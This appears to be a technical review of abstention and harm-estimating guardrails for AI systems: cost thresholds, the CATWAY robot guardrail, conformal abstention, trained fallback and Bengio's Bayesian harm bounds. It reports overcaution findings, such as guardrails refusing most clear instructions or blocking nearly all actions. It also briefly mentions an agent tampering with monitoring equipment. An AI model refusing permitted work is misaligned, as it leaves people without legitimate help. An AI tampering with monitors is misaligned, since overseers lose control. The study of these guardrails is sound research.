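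With these losses, a score that is too low can cause an unnecessary deferral, for a loss of at most 1, while a score that is too high can cause an error, which loses up to 99 more than deferring would have. So when errors are much worse than deferrals, overconfidence does far more harm than underconfidence of the same size.

A high threshold is also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passed actions are wrong, an operator needs about 300 labelled actions from above the threshold, all of them correct.

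D should include the reviewer's mistakes as well as the reviewer's time. If a review costs R and the reviewer is wrong with probability r, then D = R + r · E, and the threshold becomes

1 − r − R/E.

With R = 1, E = 100 and a reviewer who errs 2% of the time, D is 3 and the threshold falls to 0.97. If the reviewer errs 6% of the time, D is 7 and the threshold is 0.93, so taking the action with a true probability of 0.95 is better than deferring. The operator has to measure the reviewer's error rate, r, on the deferred cases, which are probably harder than average. If the system defers to a larger model instead of a person, r is that model's error rate on those cases.

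Many designers choose a coverage, the share of questions the model answers, without weighing the harm of errors against that of abstentions. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) does this with a Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Dropping the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%, and dropping 25% raised it to 92.6%. These figures imply that about 60% of the answers in the dropped quarter were right. Per 100 questions, the guardrail avoided about 10 errors but added 25 abstentions, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than 2.5 times as bad as an abstention.

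### Execute, ask or refuse

Acting and deferring are not always the only options. A robot told to put a bolt in a tray, in a workshop with three kinds of bolt, should ask which one. If the instruction would injure someone, it should refuse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a guardrail for robots that chooses among executing, asking and refusing, and derived all its thresholds from a table of costs:

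| Action | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are preferences set by the operator, not measurements. The system estimates the probability of each of the four conditions, calculates the expected loss for each action, and takes the action with the lowest.

Suppose a robot receives an instruction that is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing, p + 2(1 − p) for asking, and 4p for refusing. Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when p > 18/19, or about 0.947, and refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p < 2/5. The robot asks when p is between those two values.

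With all four conditions in play, the robot executes when

p(clear) > 5 · p(ambiguous) + 2 · p(infeasible) + 18 · p(unsafe)

and refuses when

4 · p(infeasible) + 5 · p(unsafe) > 3.

A single confidence score for "this instruction is fine" isn't enough to choose an action, because the choice also depends on what could be wrong with the instruction. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, the robot should execute it when the other 10% is all infeasible, but ask when the other 10% is all unsafe. Small changes in the unsafe probability can also change the decision. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 in the order of the table, the expected loss is 0.91 for executing and 0.98 for asking, so the robot should execute. Moving one percentage point from clear to unsafe raises the expected loss to 1.11 for executing and 0.99 for asking, so it should ask.

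Derner shows that asking is the best choice when the penalty for the question, plus the expected penalty for the decision that follows the reply, is lower than the penalty for either executing or refusing immediately. If the robot always decided correctly after the reply, every question would carry the same penalty. In the table, a question about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The extra 1 corresponds to the robot giving in once in 20 times.

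An operator can change the costs without refitting anything, because they are separate from the probabilities. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 50 changes the 18 in the first formula to 48 and doesn't change the second formula, so the robot asks more often but doesn't refuse more often.

#### When ten samples all agree

The weak point is again where the probabilities come from. The simplest method that Derner tried asks a language model ten times which of the four conditions applies and counts the votes. On the calibration data, all ten votes agreed for 74–98% of instructions, depending on the model. A unanimous vote for "clear" can't mean a probability of exactly 1, so the method adds a small number ν to every count:

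p(condition) = (votes + ν) / (10 + 4ν).

After ten votes for "clear", the three other conditions each have a probability of ν / (10 + 4ν). Under the first formula, the robot can then execute only if 10 + ν > 25ν, so ν must be below 5/12 (about 0.417). For two of the six model set-ups, the value of ν that best fitted the calibration data was slightly above this limit (0.447 and 0.562). Which side of the limit these values fell on was close to chance, but because they were above it, those guardrails never executed a clear instruction.

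CATWAY avoids this by also asking the model to grade the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household instructions, turns the votes and grades into probabilities. Derner then froze everything and tested it with three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The figures are mean costs per instruction, by the table above:

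| Method | New household instructions | Two new kinds of robot | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Model told the costs and asked to decide | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model asked to decide | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Telling the model the costs helped, but CATWAY, which applies the costs in software to estimated probabilities, helped more. Its advantage was clear on household instructions. On each of the other tests, it beat the cost-aware prompt by a statistically significant margin in only two of the six set-ups. CATWAY also needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and the prompted models had no labelled examples to learn from.

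In tests on text alone, with no robot moving, CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted person replied to its question by insisting. For any one set-up, this result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe execution of up to 2.1%. CATWAY's caution also meant that it would have executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. Derner settled on the list of candidate methods and the selection rule after seeing test results, so the exact margins may be slightly inflated.

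### Conformal abstention

Chow's rule and CATWAY both need calibrated probabilities. Conformal abstention does not. It picks the threshold directly from labelled cases, and its guarantee holds however badly calibrated the score is. In its simplest form, the designer:

1. chooses α, the largest acceptable share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong;
2. collects n labelled cases of the kind the system will meet, none of them used to build the score;
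3. counts, for each possible threshold t, the cases that score above t and are wrong, k(t);
4. picks the lowest t for which (k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α;
5. lets the system act on new cases that score above t, and makes it abstain on the rest.

With 499 labelled cases and α = 2%, the designer needs (k + 1)/500 ≤ 0.02, where k is the number of cases that are wrong and above the threshold, so k can be at most nine.

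This works because a new case from the same source as the labelled ones is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Adding 1 to the count allows for the worst possibility, that the new case is itself a confident error. The probability of acting wrongly on a new case is therefore at most α.

The guarantee still holds when the score is overconfident, but coverage falls. If every answer, right or wrong, scores above 0.9, the procedure sets the threshold higher still. If more than 2% of all cases are errors with the highest possible score, no useful threshold exists and the system abstains every time.

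The guarantee is weaker than it sounds in several ways. It limits errors as a share of all cases, and the operator usually cares about errors as a share of the actions taken, which is the selective risk. The most it implies there is

selective risk ≤ α / coverage.

If α is 2% and the system acts on 10% of cases, up to 20% of its actions could be wrong. To limit selective risk directly, a designer needs a different procedure.

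The guarantee is also an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of cases are routine and the system acts wrongly on 0.5% of them, while the other 10% are unusual and it acts wrongly on 15.5%. The overall rate is the guaranteed 2%, but the risk in an unusual case is much higher. A designer can calibrate separately for a group with enough labelled cases, but has to know in advance which groups matter. The method gives no guarantee for a single case. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets too, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that allows wrong actions at a rate above α.

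In a related method, the robot planner KnowNo picks a confidence cut-off so that the candidate actions above it include a right one in at least 1 − α of cases. The robot acts alone if exactly one action passes and otherwise asks a person for help. If that person always chooses correctly when a right action is on the list, the robot ends up with a right action in at least 1 − α of all cases. Its error rate when it acts alone can still exceed α.

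Derner objects that such guarantees cover which options are on the list, not the cost of the resulting actions, and that they lapse when the system moves to a new setting. In the same experiments, a conformal rule using the ten votes had a cost of 0.399 per household instruction, compared with CATWAY's 0.277. But the other results suggest that the practical difference can be small. In the new robot settings, where the conformal rule's guarantee no longer applied, its cost was 0.053 compared with CATWAY's 0.052, and on smart-home navigation its cost was slightly lower (0.105 against 0.120).

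### Decision models and the default of 0.50

In autumn 2026, several companies followed Jev with their own decision models, including Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. These models make a confidence-based guardrail easy to build, and their default threshold is 0.50.

Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people use this default without checking it. In their example, a model scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two perfectly, but the default would miss every failure.

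If the score is the probability of a failure, under Chow's rule a guardrail should send a case to review when the score exceeds D/E, where D is the loss from a review and E is the loss from a missed failure. The default threshold of 0.50 is therefore right only if a missed failure is twice as bad as a review. With E = 100 and D = 1, the guardrail should send every case with a failure probability above 0.01 to review.

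Husain and Saha compared default and tuned thresholds by testing six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had already labelled whether each log contained an error, such as a failed booking. The goal was at least 80% for both precision (the share of flagged logs that contained an error) and recall (the share of errors that the model flagged). Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could reach both targets with a suitable threshold. Tuning helped Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash more, but they still fell short.

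They recommend tuning the threshold with five-fold cross-validation. The designer picks a threshold on four-fifths of the labelled cases, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been used for testing. This guards against a threshold that fits only one sample. With 100 logs, though, each test uses only 20, so the estimates are rough. They also tuned for a balance of precision and recall, but an operator whose errors cost 100 times as much as a review should accept far more false alarms than that balance allows.

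A designer can also make deferral one of the model's possible answers. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small classifier on examples labelled YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means that the evidence is insufficient. The operator can also set thresholds that turn a low-probability YES into a TBD. On 44,597 test cases, the model was right 82.6% of the time. It did worst on TBD, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO. These figures come from the model's own developer, but the lower TBD score is believable because the cases that need deferral are by definition unclear.

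### Leaving the decision to the model

Often the designer writes an instruction such as "answer only if you are sure" into the prompt and the model decides whether to abstain, with no software comparing a score to a threshold. This works only if the model can estimate its chance of being correct reasonably well and applies the threshold it was given.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. The researchers turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model first had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave its choice, recalibrated using another 1,000 questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that advised caution.

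All the models analysed abstained more often when their confidence was lower, but they differed greatly in how low it had to be. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 38%, while GPT-4o reached that point at 77%. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so Gemma still answered more often than not when its confidence was not far above chance.

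By Chow's rule, these figures imply that Gemma behaved as if an error were 1.6 times as bad as an abstention, and GPT-4o as if it were about 4.3 times as bad. The prompt for both models included the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry". An operator for whom an error is 100 times as bad as a deferral could not rely on either model.

To find out whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on 500 new questions. Although the model had learned nothing new about the questions, abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered also fell,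 from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is good evidence that confidence drives the decision, but the push may have acted partly on abstention itself, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's best answer and the abstain option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between the answers and the abstain option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

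#### Following an instructed threshold

In the last experiment, the researchers prompted each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then fitted a curve to the results. If a model followed the instruction exactly, a one-point rise in confidence would offset a one-point rise in the threshold, and the model would switch abruptly from answering to abstaining.

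| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions when free to choose | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% |
| Confidence at which it abstained half the time when free to choose | 77% | 38.4% | 74.2% |
| Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | 1.80 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| Instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident | 46% | 53.5% | 75.7% |
| Rise in threshold needed to go from 50% to 73% abstention | 31 points | 17 points | 39 points |

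Gemma gave its own confidence too little weight, which leads to needless deferrals. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but by the fitted rule it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 53.5%. DeepSeek's weighting was close to right, but it shifted from answering to abstaining so gradually that the threshold influenced its decisions more than it determined them.

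The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100% for Gemma's figures. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose.

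Whether a model abstained also depended on its stated confidence, beyond the effect of its token probabilities, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. All these models are fairly old and had to answer without reasoning first. Current models may follow a threshold better, but an operator would have to test that for each model and prompt.

#### Code and robots

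Rathnasuriya and Yang tried the same kind of instruction on the four open code models whose token probabilities poorly predicted whether their programs worked. The prompt told each model to write code only if it was more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know", which would carry no penalty. In the example they print, OpenCoder was asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, but it wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. The number 3, for instance, is 2² − 1² but not a sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that all four models tended to write code instead of abstaining, but they give no abstention rates, so this is weaker evidence than the rest of their study.

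An external confidence threshold would have helped some of these models but not others. On MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 introductory programming tasks, keeping only the 10% of programs with the highest average token probability raised CodeLlama's success rate from 46.0% to 65.8%. The success rate of OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models, barely changed, going from 71.2% to 71.1%.

Robot planners seem to have a strong bias towards acting. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets, and a robot should decline or query every one. Some refer to an object that is not there, or to "that" without showing what it means. Others are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or are based on a false assumption, such as turning off a monitor that is already off. One model described each photograph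 in a fixed format, and ordinary software generated the instructions by applying rules to the description and filling in templates.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%. Models with advanced reasoning also did poorly. These figures measure whether a model detects a bad instruction, regardless of any stated confidence. But a planner that proceeds with an impossible instruction has in effect treated it as safe to execute, and a guardrail that triggers only when the planner signals doubt would not stop it.

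Adding warnings and worked examples to the prompts raised scores sharply, to a best of 93.6% for the robotics model and 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Since every instruction in the set calls for abstention, a model that declined everything would score 100%. The improved scores therefore don't show how many good instructions the same prompts would make a robot decline, and CATWAY's results suggest that the number can be substantial.

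### Training a model to fall back

Developers can also train a model to choose a safe fallback when it is likely to fail. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and c for a fallback, where c is between 0 and 1. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database, or handing the task to another model. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p, so the model should attempt the task when p > c, which is Chow's rule with a threshold of c.

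Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to produce this behaviour. The researchers first trained a small network to move through mazes, where it could try to reach the goal or take an easy path to a safe square. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, networks trained with two standard algorithms soon learned to go there every time. One of the algorithms produced a network that almost never went there when the reward was 0.1.

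Early in training, the network rarely succeeds, so falling back earns more reward than trying, and training makes falling back more likely. Once the network almost always falls back, it makes hardly any attempts to learn from. Its updates also shrink in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes, so it gets stuck.

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

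As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to try.

Because of that push, the formula no longer matches Chow's rule exactly. Suppose an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s. The formula is maximised when the model always tries if s is at least c, and otherwise tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the model would never try under Chow's rule, but would try a quarter of the time under this formula. The resulting error rate on any one problem is at most 1 − c, or 20% here.

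Arora and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics at five levels of caution at once. Each level had its own sentence in the prompt, so a user could choose the level later. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) resulted in errors on 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. The share of problems solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower.

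This is a large reduction in errors, but selective risk improved less. A model that errs on 79.1% of problems solves at most 20.9%, so the cautious version solved at most 17.8%. It erred on another 8.9%, which means at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. For a user who relies on the answers, that is much better than four in five being wrong, but at most two-thirds were correct, well below the 80% chance of success that c = 0.8 is supposed to require.

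#### Is it better to put the threshold inside or outside the model?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that training a model to abstain adds less than it seems to. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might be just as accurate if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. So they compared methods on factual questions at equal coverage, meaning that each method answered the same share of questions.

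When two methods answer the same share of questions, one can make fewer errors because it gives better answers or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers and penalising errors, beat an external threshold applied to the original model. When the threshold used semantic entropy, though, the two methods were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. The original model had got about 84% of the questions TruthRL abstained on wrong, compared with 85% for the external threshold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

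They therefore trained models only to answer correctly, and used a threshold on a probe outside the model to decide when to abstain. Across three models and three sets of questions, the average error rate among answered questions was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other ways of training abstention. The lead over TruthRL is small (17 wins in 27 comparisons). But an operator can move the external threshold without retraining the model, whereas TruthRL answered about the same share of questions even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

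Zhang and colleagues did not compare their approach with GracefulRL, which gives the user some of the same control through its levels of caution. An external threshold looks like the better default for questions with a single answer. The case for training is stronger when falling back takes skill. For example, an external threshold can stop an agent halfway through changing a database, but the agent still has to know how to restore the database.

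External thresholds also need maintenance. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, and the probe could still separate right answers from wrong ones only because the researchers refitted it on the newly trained model.

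## Guardrails that estimate the probability of harm

A guardrail can also estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. LawZero, an organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, aims to build an AI system that could do this for other AI systems. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero was still working on the system in November 2026.

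Serious harm is usually rare, so the data often fit several explanations of the world that differ on whether an action is dangerous. When a language model gives a single probability of harm, we don't know how it accounts for those differences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping the explanations separate, weighting each by its plausibility, and rejecting an action if a plausible explanation implies that it is too dangerous.

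### Averaging over theories or taking the most cautious one

A theory, in this design, is a full description of how the world produces data. It gives a probability to every possible observation, and also to the event H that a given action causes harm. After seeing data D, the system gives each theory τ a posterior probability

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ),

where P(τ) is the prior, the theory's probability before any data, and P(D | τ) is how probable the theory made the data. Developers do not have to write down a rule that defines harm. They do need data that carry information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce such data to later work.

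Suppose an agent proposes an action and four theories are still in play:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 50% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average is 7%. If the posterior is right, this is the best single estimate of the risk, and Chow's rule would use it. But only one theory is true. If it is C, the real risk is 50%, and a guardrail with a 10% limit would still allow the action.

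Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates amounts to a vote, and the right member may be in the minority. The highest estimate can never be below the true risk. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to ignore members whose theories are too implausible, which the paper does in two main ways.

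#### Proposition 3.3: independent data

The simpler method picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product

P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D),

where x is the action and its context. In the example, the products are 0.006, 0.006, 0.040 and 0.018, so the guardrail picks C and estimates the risk at 50%. Proposition 3.3 says that once there are enough observations,

P(H | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D),

where τ\* is the true theory. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. Under those conditions the posterior of the true theory approaches 1, so at some point it becomes the most probable theory. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it gives the action a higher chance of harm.

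The proposition does not specify how many observations are enough. With too few, the bound can fail. In the example, if D is the true theory, the real risk is 90% but the estimate is 50%.

#### Proposition 4.5: the plausible set

An agent's observations are not independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption. Sort the theories from most to least probable, with posteriors p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …. The nth theory belongs to the plausible set if

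pₙ ≥ α · (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that the designer chooses. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm that any theory in the set gives. With α = 1 the set contains only the most probable theory, and smaller values let in more:

| α | Plausible set | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 2% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 50% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 90% |

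With α = 0.1, the highest risk estimate among the plausible theories is 2%, below the 7% average. Taking the maximum is therefore more cautious than averaging only if the set of plausible theories is wide enough.

The proposition says how wide. If α < δ · P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H | x, τ\*, D) ≤ the maximum of P(H | x, τ, D) over the plausible set,

at every point in time and for every action. The proof rests on how far misleading data can push down the posterior of the true theory. The inverse of that posterior never rises on average, so Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a share ever grows to 1/δ times its starting price is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory keeps a posterior of at least δ times its prior. That is more than α, which is enough to keep it in the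 set.

Both propositions require the true theory to have a non-zero prior. Otherwise, the posterior can assign almost all its probability to a false theory. The size of the prior also limits α. If the prior is 1/1,000 and the designer wants 95% assurance (δ = 0.05), α has to be below 0.00005.

Realistic priors could be far smaller. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down. A true theory 100 bits long would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. A guardrail that considers theories this improbable will probably find one that predicts disaster for almost any action. The 2024 paper lists this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data comes in. One suggested remedy is a mentor who shows the agent harmless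 behaviour.

The paper also gives a case where taking the maximum has an advantage over averaging. Suppose harm depends on what actually happens under one theory, and on what the monitoring equipment records under another. As long as the equipment works, both theories predict the same data, so evidence can't favour the true one, and an average could give it little weight forever. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set, and if the true one counts tampering with the equipment as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

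### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machine arms. Each of the ten arms had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features paid. Pulling an arm gave a reward equal to its number of paying features, plus random noise.

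If a single reward went above a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the best arm's average reward, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls. Only 1,024 hidden lists were possible, so the computer could calculate the exact posterior after every pull.

Before each pull, the guardrail forbade every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit C. If it rejected all ten, the episode ended. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

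| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true probability, from the hidden list | Almost no deaths when C was small enough, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | Average over the posterior | No deaths when C was small, frequent deaths when it was larger |
| Proposition 3.3 | The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, much like Proposition 4.5 with a small α |
| Proposition 4.5 | The maximum over the plausible set | From very cautious to very risky, depending on α |

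The cheating guardrail knew the exact risk of every pull, and its agent still often died at C = 0.1. The cause is repetition. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

To keep the total below 5%, the risk per pull would have to be about 0.2% or less. The same arithmetic applies to any guardrail that checks an agent one step at a time. An agent that takes 25 independent actions, each with perfectly calibrated 95% confidence, makes at least one mistake 72% of the time.

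The guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. This risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent died so early that reward started to fall. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at the higher limits, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

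This gives only limited support for preferring the cautious maximum. Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the proposition provides no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001, and 95% assurance requires α below 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only at the most cautious settings, where the agent did very little.

#### Underestimating the most dangerous actions

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers compared the estimates from Proposition 4.5 with the true probabilities of harm. For larger values of α, the estimate was at or above the true probability much more often than the proposition required, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. When the true probability of harm was 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

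An operator who checked only the overall record would conclude that the guardrail erred on the side of caution. Expected calibration error can mislead in the same way, looking good because it averages over the actions that matter least. The problem here probably arises because a large α leaves only a few theories in the set, often without the true one. An arm that is unusually dangerous under the true theory will tend to look more ordinary under the others.

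These experiments all used exact posteriors. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes them as toy settings in which the calculations can be exact. They don't show how the guardrails behave when a neural network has to approximate the posterior, as it would in any realistic version.

### A trained predictor and its confident errors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability of any statement y given a context x. Its estimate, Q(y | x), is meant to approximate Pₙ(y | x), the posterior that an exact Bayesian calculation would give from the same n items of data.

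The training data separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a web page that a chemical is safe, the data record that they wrote this, and whether the chemical is safe remains a separate unknown. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, which is why the title uses the word "disinterested". The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

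The Predictor can serve as a confidence classifier, which returns "True" if the probability is close enough to 1, "False" if it is close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. The dangerous case is a query where the Predictor is sure and the ideal posterior is not. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the epistemic-caution failure set contains every query where

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or

Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ.

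If ρ = 0.1 and the statement is "this action will cause harm", the query is in the failure set when the Predictor puts the probability below 5% but the evidence supports more than 10%. A guardrail with a 5% harm limit would then allow an action that it would have blocked using the ideal posterior.

A single value of ρ can miss serious errors. If Q is 6% and Pₙ is 90%, the query is outside the failure set for ρ = 0.1, because 6% does not count as sure, but inside it for ρ = 0.2. The definition of epistemic caution therefore requires the failure set to become vanishingly rare for every ρ as training continues.

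The paper proves that it does, in a few lines. Any query in the set has a gap between Q and Pₙ of more than ρ/2, and the proof assumes that large gaps become vanishingly rare with enough training. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. The proof adds only that a predictor close to the ideal almost everywhere can't be confidently wrong very often.

#### Rare failures and rare dangers

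The guarantee concerns the share of queries in the failure set, over the distribution of queries the system meets in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

Dangerous actions may be just as rare. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, and 100 of them are dangerous. A Predictor that is confidently wrong on only 0.01% of queries could be wrong about all 100. A low overall failure rate is reassuring only if there is reason to think the failures are not concentrated on the dangerous actions. Failures and danger are likely to overlap in novel actions, because these are harder to predict and their dangers are less familiar.

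### A safety margin for approximation error

If the operator knows how far the Predictor can be from the ideal posterior, the guardrail can allow for it. Suppose Q is within ε of Pₙ, except on a small share of queries. To keep the ideal estimate of harm below a limit C, the guardrail lets an action through only if

Q(H | x) < C − ε.

With a limit of 1% and an error of up to 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail blocks any action with an estimate of 0.6% or more. If the error can be as large as one point, no action can pass. A strict limit on harm therefore needs a very accurate estimate. Even the best-calibrated model on ConfidenceBench had an average calibration gap of almost seven points. Errors in estimates of rare harms may well be smaller in absolute terms, but they would have to stay below one point for this guardrail to allow any action.

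The argument takes the error bound as given. It is hard to see how an operator would measure it, since calculating Pₙ exactly is impossible for any realistic problem. Comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't measure it either, because an outcome shows only whether harm happened, not how probable the evidence made it. The 2025 plan suggests using existing statistical methods to estimate the network's error and tightening the threshold accordingly, while the 2026 paper leaves an explicit error estimator to future work.

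### Measuring the harm that an action adds

The guardrail in the 2026 paper does not set a limit on the total probability of harm. It compares releasing an output with withholding it:

excess = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)),

where c is the context and the logit, as before, is the log-odds. If the excess reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the output. A background danger that the system can't affect therefore does not cause it to block everything.

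Log-odds measure risk in relative terms, which has some odd effects:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.41 |

A threshold of 0.5 would block the outputs in the top two rows and release the one in the bottom row, even though that output adds ten percentage points of risk. This seems reasonable for catastrophes that should almost never happen, where doubling the risk is serious, but it is less suitable for common harms.

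To avoid infinite values, the paper also replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum. The designer has to choose these limits carefully, because a minimum of 0.1% would set both probabilities in the top row to 0.1% and make the excess zero.

The comparison also assumes that withholding an output is the safe choice, which is not true for a system that warns people about gas leaks. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

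Repeated risks are a problem here too. If each release adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and these increases add up, 50 releases raise the probability from 0.1% to about 13%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use, and states that the check on each query does not enforce it. Someone has to verify or assume that even a guardrail using the ideal posterior would stay within that limit. One option the paper mentions is dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

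### What the safety theorem leaves out

The paper's main theorem is about whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm above the limit for the whole period. It says

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

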